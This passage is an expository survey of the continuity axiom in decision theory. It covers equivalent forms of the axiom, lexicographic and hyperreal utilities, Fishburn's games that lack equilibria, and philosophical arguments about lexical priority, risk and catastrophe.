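- Exact indifference: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Mixture continuity, which is Herstein and Milnor's axiom: the values of α at which αp + (1−α)q ≿ r form a closed set, and so do those with the reverse ranking.
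- Topological continuity: for any r, the lotteries at least as good as r form a closed set, and so do the lotteries at most as good as r. A sequence of lotteries that are all at least as good as r can't converge to one that is worse, whatever path it takes.

Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, work out which forms imply which. Their results make the first three equivalent for preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. With finitely many outcomes, the fourth is equivalent to them too. (Exact indifference has a second life in measurement theory under the name of solvability. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) derives the Archimedean form from it, with the help of a condition that something always lies between two unequal options.)

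The equivalence depends on which probabilities are available. *Utility theory based on rational probabilities* (Shepherdson, 1980) studies the case where they are all rational. Suppose a drinker's utilities are 1 for tea, 1/√2 for coffee and 0 for milk. With only rational probabilities, this drinker satisfies the Archimedean form but not exact indifference, because a gamble between tea and milk matches coffee only if the probability of tea is 1/√2, which is irrational. No two different changes are tied for this drinker, so there is nothing to merge, and the changes form a two-dimensional space if we multiply only by rational numbers. They still fit on the real line, as Hölder's theorem requires, with values a + b/√2, where a and b are rational.

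Pruss (2024), in *The hyperreals and the von Neumann*, instead considers allowing more probabilities than usual, by using hyperreal numbers. These include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. An infinitesimal chance of immortality can then be exactly as good as green socks, even for someone who values immortality infinitely more. Half that chance is worse than the socks and double is better, so the Archimedean form holds as well. Continuity therefore excludes infinite ratios of value only when the probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

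Without independence, mixture continuity is weaker than topological continuity, because it checks only straight lines. Uyanik and Khan illustrate the gap with a function that Genocchi and Peano published in 1884:

f(x, y) = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0.

The function f approaches 0 along every straight line into the origin, but it equals 1 everywhere on the curve x = y² except at the origin. An agent who ranks the points of a plane by f satisfies mixture continuity, yet the other points on the curve are all equally good and converge to the origin, which is worse. When there are finitely many outcomes, independence prevents this by making the indifference classes flat and parallel.

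With infinitely many outcomes, topological continuity can be stronger than the first three forms, even if independence holds. Suppose someone needs $100 for a train ticket and has no other use for money, so any sum of at least $100 has utility 1 and any smaller sum has utility 0. This person maximises expected utility and satisfies the first three forms. But $99, $99.90, $99.99 and so on are all no better than $0, and they converge to $100, which is better. Topological continuity therefore fails if we treat nearby sums as nearby lotteries.

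The forms are also not equivalent without completeness. Suppose a host regards one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when it gives both guests, Ann and Ben, at least as much expected utility. Let p give each guest 1, q give Ann 0 and Ben 1, and r give each guest 0. Then p ≻ q ≻ r, but no genuine mixture of p and r is better than q, because every such mixture gives Ben less than 1. Mixture continuity holds but the Archimedean form fails, even though nothing here is infinitely valuable. If the host instead ranks one lottery above another only when both guests strictly gain, and treats lotteries as equally good only when they give both guests the same, then the Archimedean form holds and mixture continuity fails.

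McCarthy and Mikkola prove that a slightly stronger Archimedean axiom, together with mixture continuity, transitivity and independence, implies completeness for any agent with at least one strict preference. Under the stronger axiom, if p ≻ q, then mixing a small enough chance of any third lottery into p leaves it better than q, even if the agent can't compare the third lottery with q. They present the theorem as an impossibility result because many people doubt completeness but regard continuity as harmless.

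### An order that no real numbers fit

The socks person has no linear utility function, and no other real-valued function matches their ranking of all the lotteries either.

Let x be the chance of immortality and y the chance that the socks are green. The pairs (x, y) fill a square. The person compares the chances of immortality first and compares the chances of green socks only to break ties. This lexicographic order satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence.

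Suppose a function f gives every point of the square a real number, with higher numbers for better points. For each x, the point (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is an interval between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). The intervals for different values of x don't overlap, because if x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the whole interval for x′ lies above the one for x.

This gives an interval for every real number x from 0 to 1, and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that none of the others contain. All the fractions can go in one list, so there can be only countably many of these intervals. But there are uncountably many real numbers from 0 to 1, meaning that no infinite list contains them all, so f can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on f being linear or continuous, so dropping the requirement that utility be an expectation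 would not make such an f possible.

This argument depends on the number of options. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) proves that complete and transitive preferences always have a real-valued ranking if there are only countably many indifference classes. He lists the classes and numbers them in turn. The first gets 0. The mth gets m if it is better than all the earlier ones, −m if it is worse than all of them, and otherwise a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours among them. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers.

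If x and y can only be fractions, real numbers can therefore rank the socks person's preferences, but no linear utility function can represent them. Suppose U were a linear utility function that assigned 0 to red socks without immortality. The person prefers any positive chance ε of immortality to guaranteed green socks, so εU(immortality) would have to exceed U(green socks) for every positive fraction ε. That is possible only if U(green socks) is 0 or less, but U(green socks) must be positive because the person prefers green socks to red.

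Fishburn gives an exact test for sets of any size. Complete and transitive preferences have a real-valued ranking if and only if there is a countable set of options such that whenever p ≻ q, some option z in the countable set satisfies p ≿ z ≿ q. The square fails this test because it would need a different z for each value of x.

### Real values without independence

Fishburn's test doesn't involve mixtures, which suggests that real values have little to do with independence. A theorem Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 confirms this. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, it implies that any preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and topological continuity have a continuous real-valued utility function. The general version covers any space that is connected (all in one piece) and separable (with a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point). Uyanik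 and Khan trace the idea to a 1941 paper by Samuel Eilenberg on preferences without ties, and complain that economists have neglected it.

The main step is to show that the preferences pass Fishburn's test. Suppose p ≻ q. By continuity and completeness, the lotteries better than q form an open set (one that contains everything close enough to each of its members), and so do the lotteries worse than p. Every lottery is in at least one of these sets, since anything no better than q is worse than p. The space of lotteries is in one piece, so two non-empty open sets that cover it must overlap. The overlap is also open, so it contains a lottery whose probabilities are all rational. There are countably many such lotteries, so they can serve as the countable set in the test. A further argument removes any jumps from the resulting function.

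For example, a parent might rather toss a coin for the car than give it to either child. Let α be the son's chance of getting it, and suppose the parent ranks lotteries by α(1−α). This gives every lottery a real number, with the highest at α = ½. But no linear function can represent these preferences, since a linear function of α can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Independence rules out these preferences by requiring the values to be expectations.

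The same holds when the values aren't single real numbers. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that any complete and transitive preferences, over any set of options, have a utility function whose values are possibly infinite lists of real numbers, ordered lexicographically. McCarthy and colleagues extend this to incomplete preferences by giving each option several lists. One option is then at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every list. Adding independence doesn't change the kind of values, but it lets us choose a linear function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, write the values that come from independence and transitivity alone as matrices of real numbers, with each list as a row.

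The table shows what kind of value each combination of axioms guarantees. Every row assumes that preferences are transitive and that each lottery is at least as good as itself. The result in the second row comes from Melvin Hausner. Continuity means mixture continuity in the third row and topological continuity in the fifth, and both rows assume finitely many outcomes.

| Axioms kept, besides transitivity | Value of a lottery | Is the value an expectation? |
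|---|---|---|
| Completeness, independence, continuity | One real number | Yes |
| Completeness, independence | A list of real numbers in lexicographic order | Yes, in every entry |
| Independence, continuity | One real number from each function in a set; p ≿ q only if all of them agree | Yes, for every function |
| Independence | Several lists in lexicographic order; p ≿ q only if all of them agree | Yes, in every entry |
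| Completeness, continuity | One real number | Not in general |
| Completeness | A list of real numbers in lexicographic order, or one real number if there are countably many indifference classes | Not in general |

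## Without continuity: utilities as ranked lists of numbers

An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, still maximises expected utility. Each utility is now a list of real numbers, and the agent compares the lists lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered such utilities in 1947, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in a chapter of *Decision Processes* (1954). Suppes (1955) reviewed the book and found it uneven, but counted Hausner's results among the definitive ones.

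### Hausner's theorem

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the version for finitely many outcomes. With n outcomes, preferences satisfy the three axioms exactly when there are linear functions U₁, …, Uₖ, with k at most n − 1, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≿ q exactly when (U₁(p), …, Uₖ(p)) ≥L (U₁(q), …, Uₖ(q)).

Here ≥L means that the two lists are the same or the left one is higher at the first entry where they differ. Every entry is an ordinary expected utility.

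Suppose the person who would give up green socks for any chance of immortality faces three outcomes: red socks with immortality, green socks, and red socks. These outcomes can have utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Red socks with a 1% chance of immortality then have expected utility (0.01, 0), which ranks above (0, 1), the utility of green socks.

### Peeling off the levels

Hausner's proof uses linear algebra. Blume and colleagues sketch another, which works by finding the most important level, setting it aside and repeating the process on what remains.

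It works with changes, the differences between lotteries from the previous section. Let H be the set of improvements, meaning changes that are strictly better than no change. Sums and positive multiples of improvements are also improvements, so H is a convex cone. Since H doesn't contain the zero change, the separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat boundary through zero with all of H on one side, though some of H may lie on the boundary itself. U₁ measures how far a change is from the boundary, counting H's side as positive.

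For the socks person, we can write a change as (a, b), where a is the change in the chance of immortality and b is the change in the chance of green socks. The improvements are all the changes with a > 0, whatever b is, and those with a = 0 and b > 0. The boundary is the line a = 0, and U₁ is a. But half of that line consists of improvements, and U₁ is 0 for all of them, just as it is for no change. So we keep only the changes on the line and repeat the argument there. This gives U₂ = b, and no improvements are left over.

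For the tea drinker, whose preferences satisfy continuity, every change on the first boundary is a tie, so the procedure stops after one level. In general, each round confines the remaining improvements to a space with at least one fewer dimension. The space of changes starts with n − 1 dimensions, so there are at most n − 1 levels.

The lists must also assign 0 at every level to any change v that the agent is indifferent to. Adding any positive or negative multiple of v to an improvement, however large the multiple, gives another improvement. If U₁(v) were not 0, adding a large enough multiple with the right sign would move the improvement across the boundary. The same argument works at each later level. By completeness, every other change is either an improvement or the reverse of one, so the lists rank all the lotteries correctly.

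### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, a short list may still be enough. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) describes an investor who maximises expected money and breaks ties by choosing the smaller variance. Variance is the expected square of the money minus the square of the expected money, so it isn't linear. But when two gambles have the same expected money, the one with the smaller expected square has the smaller variance, and expected squares are linear. The investor's utility for x dollars is therefore the list (x, −x²). The investor prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of $0 or $20, but switches if the $20 becomes $20.01.

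Other preferences need infinitely many levels. One example has an endless sequence of better and better prizes, where any chance of the next prize is worth more than the certainty of the one before it. To compare two different lotteries, the agent finds the best prize whose probability differs between them and takes the lottery more likely to give it. Such a prize always exists because each lottery has finitely many outcomes. These preferences satisfy the three axioms, but no level is the most important, so no list of expected utilities with a first entry can represent them. The utility has to be a table with one number for each prize, and the agent compares two tables at the best prize where their numbers differ.

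Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces* (1952) supplied the mathematics for the general case, a version of Hahn's embedding theorem, which extends Hölder's theorem to ordered groups with infinite ratios. Nakamura points out that Hausner's general method isn't constructive and doesn't show how many levels an agent needs. Hausner's method also requires the regrouping condition on mixtures. Lotteries satisfy this condition automatically, and Herstein and Milnor did without it.

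### A catastrophe

Suppose the drinker's cup might be poisoned, and no improvement in the drink is worth any extra chance of poison. Poison can then have utility (−1, 0), tea (0, 1), coffee (0, 0.6) and milk (0, 0). The last column of the table uses a different utility function for the same preferences, in which poison is (−1, −100) and the drinks are unchanged.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Expected utility with poison at (−1, −100) |
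|---|---|---|
| Milk for certain | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 99% tea, 1% poison | (−0.01, 0.99) | (−0.01, −0.01) |
| 99% coffee, 1% poison | (−0.01, 0.594) | (−0.01, −0.406) |

The drinker likes milk least of the three drinks but chooses it here, because it carries no risk of poison. The other two lotteries are equally dangerous, so the drinker compares their second entries and prefers the one with tea. The drinker would also prefer a fourth lottery, which gives poison with probability 0.99% and milk otherwise, to both of the lotteries with a 1% risk.

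Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive utilities of this form from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, mixing any positive chance of the catastrophe into a safe lottery makes it worse than every other safe lottery. They also assume Hausner's three axioms for all lotteries, continuity for the safe ones, and a strict preference between at least two safe outcomes. They prove that exactly this kind of two-entry utility represents the preferences, whereas Hausner's theorem leaves the number of levels open. They aim to use such utilities as rewards for artificial agents. John Chipman had earlier used two levels in the same way for an investor who minimises the chance of bankruptcy and only then maximises expected wealth.

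The calibration from the standard proof fails at the same step as it did for the green socks. Coffee has a flip point, but the gamble at that point is not exactly as good as coffee. On the scale from poison to tea, coffee is better than every gamble with any chance of poison and worse than certain tea, so its flip point is 1.

Suppose we use the flip points as utilities anyway. Tea, coffee and milk all get 1, and poison gets 0. Apart from the choice of zero, this is the first level of the drinker's utility. Calibrating the drinks again on a scale from milk to tea gives the second level.

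### How unique the lists are

With a single level, we can replace u by au + b and nothing else. With several, each level can also absorb multiples of the levels above it. Blume and colleagues give the rule: V₁, …, Vₖ represent the same preferences as U₁, …, Uₖ exactly when, for each level i,

Vᵢ = aᵢ₁U₁ + … + aᵢᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢᵢ > 0.

The other coefficients can be any real numbers. In matrix form, this is V = AU + b, where A is lower triangular (all entries above the diagonal are 0) and has positive numbers on the diagonal.

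The last column of the table adds 100 times the first entry to the second. The ranking stays the same because the second entry matters only between lotteries with the same chance of poison, and those all get the same addition. The gap between the two risky lotteries is 0.396 in both columns. But the second entry of the tea gamble falls from above milk's to below it. So there is no answer to how bad poison would be at the second level if we set aside its infinite badness.

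Adding even a small multiple of the second entry to the first would change the drinker's preferences. If the first entry included a thousandth of the second, tea could make up for a small enough chance of poison.

The diagonal numbers are independent of one another, so each level has its own unit, with no exchange rate between levels. Ratios of steps within a level are still meaningful as long as the higher levels don't change. The step from coffee to tea is still two thirds of the step from milk to coffee, because neither step alters the chance of poison.

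### Levels as classes of preferences

Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the levels of the lists from the agent's preferences, so the agent need not keep a separate score for each level. Nakamura gives the construction in detail.

Whenever p ≻ q, the lotteries ranked from q up to p form a preference interval. We can measure each lottery in the interval by its flip point among the mixtures of p and q, as with the drinks and poison. This measure is linear and never reverses a preference, but it can give the same number to lotteries that are not equally good. Fishburn puts two intervals in the same class if both have positive length when measured on the smallest interval that contains them both.

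On the scale from poison to tea, milk is at 1 and the gamble with a 1% chance of poison and a 99% chance of tea is at 0.99. The interval between them therefore has positive length and belongs to the same class as the whole scale. The interval from milk to tea has length 0 on that scale, so it belongs to another class.

Sorting the drinker's intervals this way puts those whose ends differ in the chance of poison into one class, which covers every lottery. The other intervals form a separate class for each chance of poison below 1, and each of these classes covers only the lotteries with exactly that chance. These smaller classes don't overlap, but each lies inside the large one. The number of levels is the depth of this nesting, which is two. For an agent who satisfies continuity and isn't indifferent between all lotteries, all the intervals fall into one class.

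Fishburn could then guarantee finite lists even with infinitely many outcomes, by assuming a limit on how many classes can nest inside one another. Nakamura objects that this assumption is about classes we have constructed, while an axiom should describe preferences directly. His replacement axiom applies to series of lotteries in descending order of preference. For two levels, take x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃ ≻ x₄, and suppose that the step from x₁ to x₂ is infinitely larger than the step from x₂ to x₃, meaning that any chance of x₁, however small, with x₃ otherwise, is preferred to x₂ for certain. The axiom then requires x₃ to be better than some mixture of x₂ and x₄, so that the step from x₂ to x₃ is not also infinitely larger than the step from x₃ to x₄. A limit of n levels allows at most n − 1 such drops in a row. If n is 1, the axiom reduces to half of ordinary continuity, and the other half follows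 from independence.

### Infinitesimals

We can also turn the lists back into single numbers by using the hyperreals. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and write (a, b) as a + bε. No real multiple of ε can make up for a real difference in a, so

a + bε > c + dε exactly when a > c, or a = c and b > d.

This is the lexicographic order. Poison now has utility −1, milk 0, coffee 0.6ε and tea ε. The risky gamble on tea has expected utility −0.01 + 0.99ε. A third level would use ε², a fourth ε³, and so on. For infinitely many outcomes, Pruss uses a construction called an ultraproduct to combine the representations of all the finite parts into one hyperreal utility function.

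Unlike lists, hyperreal numbers allow ordinary arithmetic, including division. Calibration also works again if the probabilities can be hyperreal, as in the socks example. Let δ be the chance of poison at which a gamble between tea and poison is exactly as good as coffee. Then (1 − δ)ε − δ = 0.6ε, so δ = 0.4ε/(1 + ε), which is a little less than 0.4ε. Pruss shows that one can always extend the agent's preferences to mixtures with hyperreal probabilities so that every such equation has a solution.

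But the extension depends on an arbitrary choice of ε. Replacing ε with 2ε or ε² would leave the ranking of all lotteries with real probabilities unchanged, though ε² would make δ infinitely smaller. So the drinker's preferences between ordinary lotteries don't determine δ, and hyperreal utilities contain no more information about those preferences than the lists do. Surreal numbers, a still larger system, would work equally well.

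### Levels of belief

An agent can also have levels of belief and an ordinary, one-level utility function. To model this, we need choices where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. An act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world, and we have to infer both beliefs and utilities from the agent's preferences between acts. In the standard theory, an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and two further conditions has a single utility function and a single probability distribution over states.

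That theory has trouble with states of probability zero. Suppose the drinker is certain that the kettle works and must choose between these acts:

- f gives tea if the kettle works and coffee from a flask if it doesn't.
- g gives tea if the kettle works and milk if it doesn't.
- h gives coffee if the kettle works and tea from a flask if it doesn't.

Both f and g have expected utility 1, so the drinker is indifferent between them, even though f is never worse than g and might be better. This conflicts with the principle of admissibility, which rules out acts like g. The drinker could satisfy the principle by giving every state a positive probability. But Hyogo (2009), in *A Survey on Axiomatic Development of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, points out that this is too restrictive for game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If the players do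 not randomise, each must be certain of what the others will do.

In a 1991 paper, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel solved this by requiring continuity only among acts that differ in a single state, so no outcome in a state is infinitely better or worse than another outcome in that state. Given the other axioms, the agent has one utility function u and a ranked list of probability distributions p₁, …, pₖ, which they call a lexicographic probability system. The agent computes each act's expected utility under each distribution and compares the resulting lists lexicographically.

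Let p₁ give probability 1 to the kettle working and p₂ give probability 1 to it not working. Then f has the list (1, 0.6), g has (1, 0) and h has (0.6, 1), so the drinker prefers f to g and g to h. The drinker treats a broken kettle as infinitely less relevant than a working one, but doesn't ignore it.

The second distribution also supplies the drinker's beliefs if the kettle does break. Ordinary probability theory can't supply them, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. This problem often arises in games, since a player's plan must cover moves that the opponents are certain not to make. David Kreps and Robert Wilson filled in such beliefs using a ranked series of hypotheses about how people play the game. Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems specify beliefs given every possible event, including those of probability zero. Blume and colleagues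 show that a lexicographic probability system is equivalent to a conditional probability system as long as no state has positive probability under more than one distribution.

Hyogo and Youichiro Higashi extended the idea to agents whose states we have to infer from their choices between menus. Hyogo's example is a woman who loves peanut butter but has become allergic to it. She prefers any orange that is sweet with probability above 0.9 to a menu offering a choice between bread with peanut butter and an orange that is sweet with probability 0.9. But she prefers that menu to the 0.9 orange alone, in case her allergy disappears. Her preference for the orange over the menu therefore holds at every probability above 0.9 and reverses at exactly 0.9. This violates continuity, although she doesn't regard any food as infinitely valuable.

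If both the utilities and the beliefs have levels, the probabilities are no longer numbers. In the ordinary theory, a state's probability scales the agent's utilities in that state. When utilities are lists, the scaling factor can be a matrix, as in the uniqueness rule. In *Lexicographic State-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, LaValle and Fishburn (1991) therefore obtain matrices where the usual construction gives subjective probabilities.

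### Ignoring what is infinitely smaller

The socks person chooses green socks over red whenever the chances of immortality are equal. Someone else might think the socks don't matter at all when immortality is at stake. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* develops a theory for people of the second kind, which weakens independence as well as continuity.

Lehmann compares two lottery tickets with the same chance of winning a week in Hawaii. The second ticket also gives losers a copy of their favourite magazine. Independence requires anyone who likes the magazine to prefer the second ticket. Lehmann thinks it can be rational to be indifferent between them, because people often buy a ticket with only the main prize in mind.

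Utilities in Lehmann's theory are hyperreal numbers, and agents ignore differences that are relatively infinitesimal. For positive x and y, Lehmann calls x qualitatively larger than y if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. Suppose the holiday is worth 1, the magazine a positive infinitesimal ε, and nothing 0. Both tickets give a 10% chance of the holiday, but the first otherwise gives nothing and the second otherwise gives the magazine. The tickets are then worth 0.1 and 0.1 + 0.9ε. The relative difference is infinitesimal, so the buyer is indifferent, whereas a lexicographic agent with the same utilities would prefer the second ticket. Lehmann's buyer would still choose the magazine over nothing, because the relative difference between ε and 0 is 1.

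Completeness and transitivity hold in this theory. Independence holds too, unless the third lottery in the mixture is infinitely better than the two the agent is comparing. The zero point of the utilities now matters. If we add 1 to every utility, the magazine is worth 1 + ε and having nothing is worth 1, so the buyer becomes indifferent between them.

The theory also covers a form of maximin, the rule of judging an option by its worst possible result. Let milk be worth −1, coffee −ε and tea −ε². If two lotteries have different chances of milk, the agent prefers the one with the lower chance. If they have the same positive chance of milk, the agent is indifferent between them, whatever the other possible results. The chance of coffee matters only when neither lottery can give milk. No lexicographic utility function can represent these preferences, because they violate independence.

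This flexibility means giving up admissibility. An indifferent buyer may well take the ticket without the magazine, even though the ticket with it costs no more and is at least as good whatever the draw. Lehmann concedes that not everybody thinks like this buyer, since real lotteries often offer consolation prizes.

### Games without equilibria

Dropping continuity causes the most trouble in game theory. When utilities are real numbers, every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Robert Thrall, whose chapter followed Hausner's in the 1954 book, concluded that non-Archimedean utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". Later writers repeated this, and Fishburn admits in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that he believed it too until he found a counterexample with two strategies for each player.

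Put as a story, Fishburn's game is between a hider, who chooses the cellar or the attic, and a seeker, who looks in one of them. Finding the hider in the cellar is worth (1, 0) to the seeker, finding the hider in the attic is worth (0, 1), and failing is worth (0, 0). The hider's utilities are the negatives of these. If the seeker looks in the cellar with probability a and the hider is there with probability p, the seeker's expected utility is

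(ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)).

If p is above 0, the seeker must always look in the cellar, because any chance of success there outweighs everything in the attic. The hider should then always choose the attic, which makes p equal to 0. But if p is 0, the seeker should always look in the attic, and the hider should then move to the cellar. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

The seeker doesn't even have a safest strategy. If a is above 0, the hider's most damaging choice is the attic, which leaves the seeker with (0, 1 − a), so a smaller positive a is always better for the seeker. But if a is 0, the hider can choose the cellar and leave the seeker with (0, 0), which is worse than the seeker's worst result for any positive a below 1. The hider's safest strategy is the attic.

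It would not be enough for both players to have safest strategies either. In another of Fishburn's games, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if they match. The first player also likes showing heads, but only as a tie-breaker. Each player's safest strategy is to show heads half the time. But if the second player does this, the first player wins half the time whatever they show, so they show heads every time. The second player should then always show tails. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) attributes such failures to the different levels having different equilibria. In this game, the first player randomises evenly in the equilibrium for winning alone, but always shows heads if only the tie-breaker counts.

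Fishburn proved that part of the usual theory still holds. If an equilibrium exists, each player's strategy in it is that player's safest one. If there are several equilibria, they are all equally good, and pairing one player's strategy from one with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. He still judged game theory without continuity to be "rather barren".

The hiding game does have an equilibrium if the cellar is worth only a finite number M times as much as the attic. Both players then choose the cellar with probability 1/(M + 1), which is about one in a thousand if M is 1,000. As M grows, these probabilities approach 0, but at 0 the seeker always finds the hider in the attic, so the limit isn't an equilibrium. With hyperreal utilities of 1 for the cellar and ε for the attic, the equilibrium probability is ε/(1 + ε). *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders*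 (2021) explains that an equilibrium always exists with hyperreal utilities, because Nash's theorem carries over to the hyperreal numbers. The players would then need to randomise with infinitesimal probabilities, which no coin or dice with ordinary probabilities can produce.

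## Arguments for and against the continuity axiom

Continuity rules out infinitely important outcomes, so the debate is about whether a reasonable agent could regard one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another.

### A penny against death

The usual counterexample has three outcomes: living on with an extra penny, living on without it, and dying now. Most people prefer them in that order. Continuity then requires them to prefer some gamble between the penny and death to living on without the penny. Many people object that no chance of gaining a penny is worth any risk of death.

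The axiom leaves open how small the risk has to be. Let living on have utility 0, the penny 1 and death −D. A gamble that gives death with chance r and the penny otherwise has expected utility (1 − r) − rD, which is above 0 when r is less than 1/(D + 1). If death is a trillion times as bad as the penny is good, the person should accept risks below about one in a trillion and refuse larger ones. Refusing a one-in-a-million risk is therefore compatible with continuity. A person violates the axiom only by refusing every risk, even one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a figure that *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2005) takes from the textbook debate.

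Defenders of continuity usually reply that people take such risks every day, for example when they drive across town to save a few dollars or cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, describes someone crossing back over a road for a dropped £5 note. But as Stefánsson notes, the danger may never have occurred to these people, in which case their choices reveal little about how they would weigh it. Even if they did weigh it, their choices show at most that accepting a small risk can be reasonable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether someone who stays at home, because no bargain is worth the risk, must be unreasonable, and other people's choices can't answer that question.

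Repeated refusals are harder to defend. Suppose someone turns down a million offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. They have given up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not. An agent who satisfies the other three axioms can't use that reply. Suppose the agent would refuse each gamble no matter how much money they already had. By independence, each added gamble makes the combination worse, so by transitivity the agent must also reject the million gambles taken together. An agent who would accept a million dollars at that total risk must therefore accept at least one of the one-dollar gambles.

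The philosopher Larry Temkin built a similar chain in 2001. It starts with an income of more than $1 million a year and goes down to nothing, a dollar at a time. Temkin assumed continuity only for neighbouring incomes, where it seems harmless: a good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one. He argued that continuity must then hold for the extremes too, so that a rich person should risk destitution for a dollar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumed expected utility, which already implies continuity, and they supplied a better one. Take four incomes in descending order, a, b, c and d, with

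b ∼ pa + (1−p)c and c ∼ qb + (1−q)d.

Replacing c in the first gamble with the second gamble gives

b ∼ pa + (1−p)[qb + (1−q)d].

So *b* is exactly as good as a gamble with a (1−p)(1−q) chance of *d*, whose best prize is still only *a*. Repeating this step with lower and lower incomes eventually introduces a chance of having no income at all.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz respond by rejecting continuity even for neighbouring incomes. As income falls, at some point it stops being satisfactory, and a person might reasonably refuse to risk crossing that line for the chance of another dollar. The line is vague, so continuity doesn't clearly fail at any particular dollar, just as no particular grain separates a heap of sand from a few grains. Stefánsson reaches Temkin's conclusion without independence, by assuming that better odds can always make up for a slightly worse bottom prize. He avoids the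 conclusion by limiting that assumption to outcomes that aren't catastrophic.

An agent who rejects continuity but keeps the other three axioms can't leave the line between destitution and having enough vague. Their utilities are lists of numbers, compared by the first entry, with later entries used only to break ties. If they refuse any risk of destitution for the sake of a dollar, the first entry has to drop at some particular dollar, which is then infinitely more important than the dollars above it. Such a threshold is hard to believe in for income, and also for death, since one can get from a long life to death today by removing a minute at a time.

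### The case for strict priorities

Critics of continuity have a better case where morality seems to give one consideration lexical priority over another, meaning that no quantity of the lesser good can outweigh the higher consideration. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, collects examples. Immanuel Kant held that one must keep one's promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Robert Nozick seems to have thought it always wrong to violate people's rights against coercion. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of merely sensory ones, and Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a similar structure for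 severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* uses a plainer example, the claim that no number of mild headaches is as bad as an innocent person's death. If every headache adds the same amount of badness and a death is only finitely bad, then enough headaches are worse than a death, and one should let somebody die to prevent them. Many people find that conclusion harder to accept than a violation of continuity.

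But these are claims about choices with certain results, whereas continuity concerns lotteries. One can accept the priorities and keep the axiom by limiting the total value of the lesser good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies a certain killing, but saving enough lives justifies any risk of killing below 10%. All the utilities are real numbers, so continuity holds. The drawback is that each additional life must eventually count for less and less.

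Without a ceiling, one might give death a utility of minus infinity. Martin Smith describes a doctor with three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. Each drug then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Ranked lists avoid this problem by putting the safest drug first.

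### The problem of risk

Lists don't remove the other difficulty with uncertain results. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised it for absolute prohibitions, and Huemer extended it to lexical priorities of every kind. The argument has six steps:

1. Some harm is so serious that no quantity of a lesser good justifies causing it for certain.
2. Almost every act has some chance of causing the harm, and almost no act is certain to cause it.
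3. The priority must therefore apply at every positive probability, or only at certainty, or above some threshold in between.
4. If it applies at every positive probability, the lesser good almost never matters.
5. If it applies only at certainty, the priority itself almost never matters.
6. If it applies above a threshold, acts that are separately permissible can be jointly forbidden.

An agent whose utilities are ranked lists gives the first item priority at every positive probability, however small. Martin Smith imagines a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If the drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone and staying at home has none, the agent must stay at home, however many friends have headaches. In reality, staying at home has risks too, so the agent does whatever makes a death least likely. But nearly every act changes the chance of a death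 slightly, so the headaches almost never affect the choice. In Huemer's examples, a state that won't risk punishing the innocent can't punish anyone, and donors who put artistic masterpieces first must give all their money to the arts, since almost anybody has some chance of producing one.

If the priority applies only when an outcome is certain, it has no practical use, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece and no conviction is certain to be mistaken.

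Risks that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it. Suppose a court may punish a defendant whose chance of being innocent is below 5%. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer's later restatement of the argument, considers two defendants who are each 4% likely to be innocent. The court may convict either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the rule forbids convicting both.

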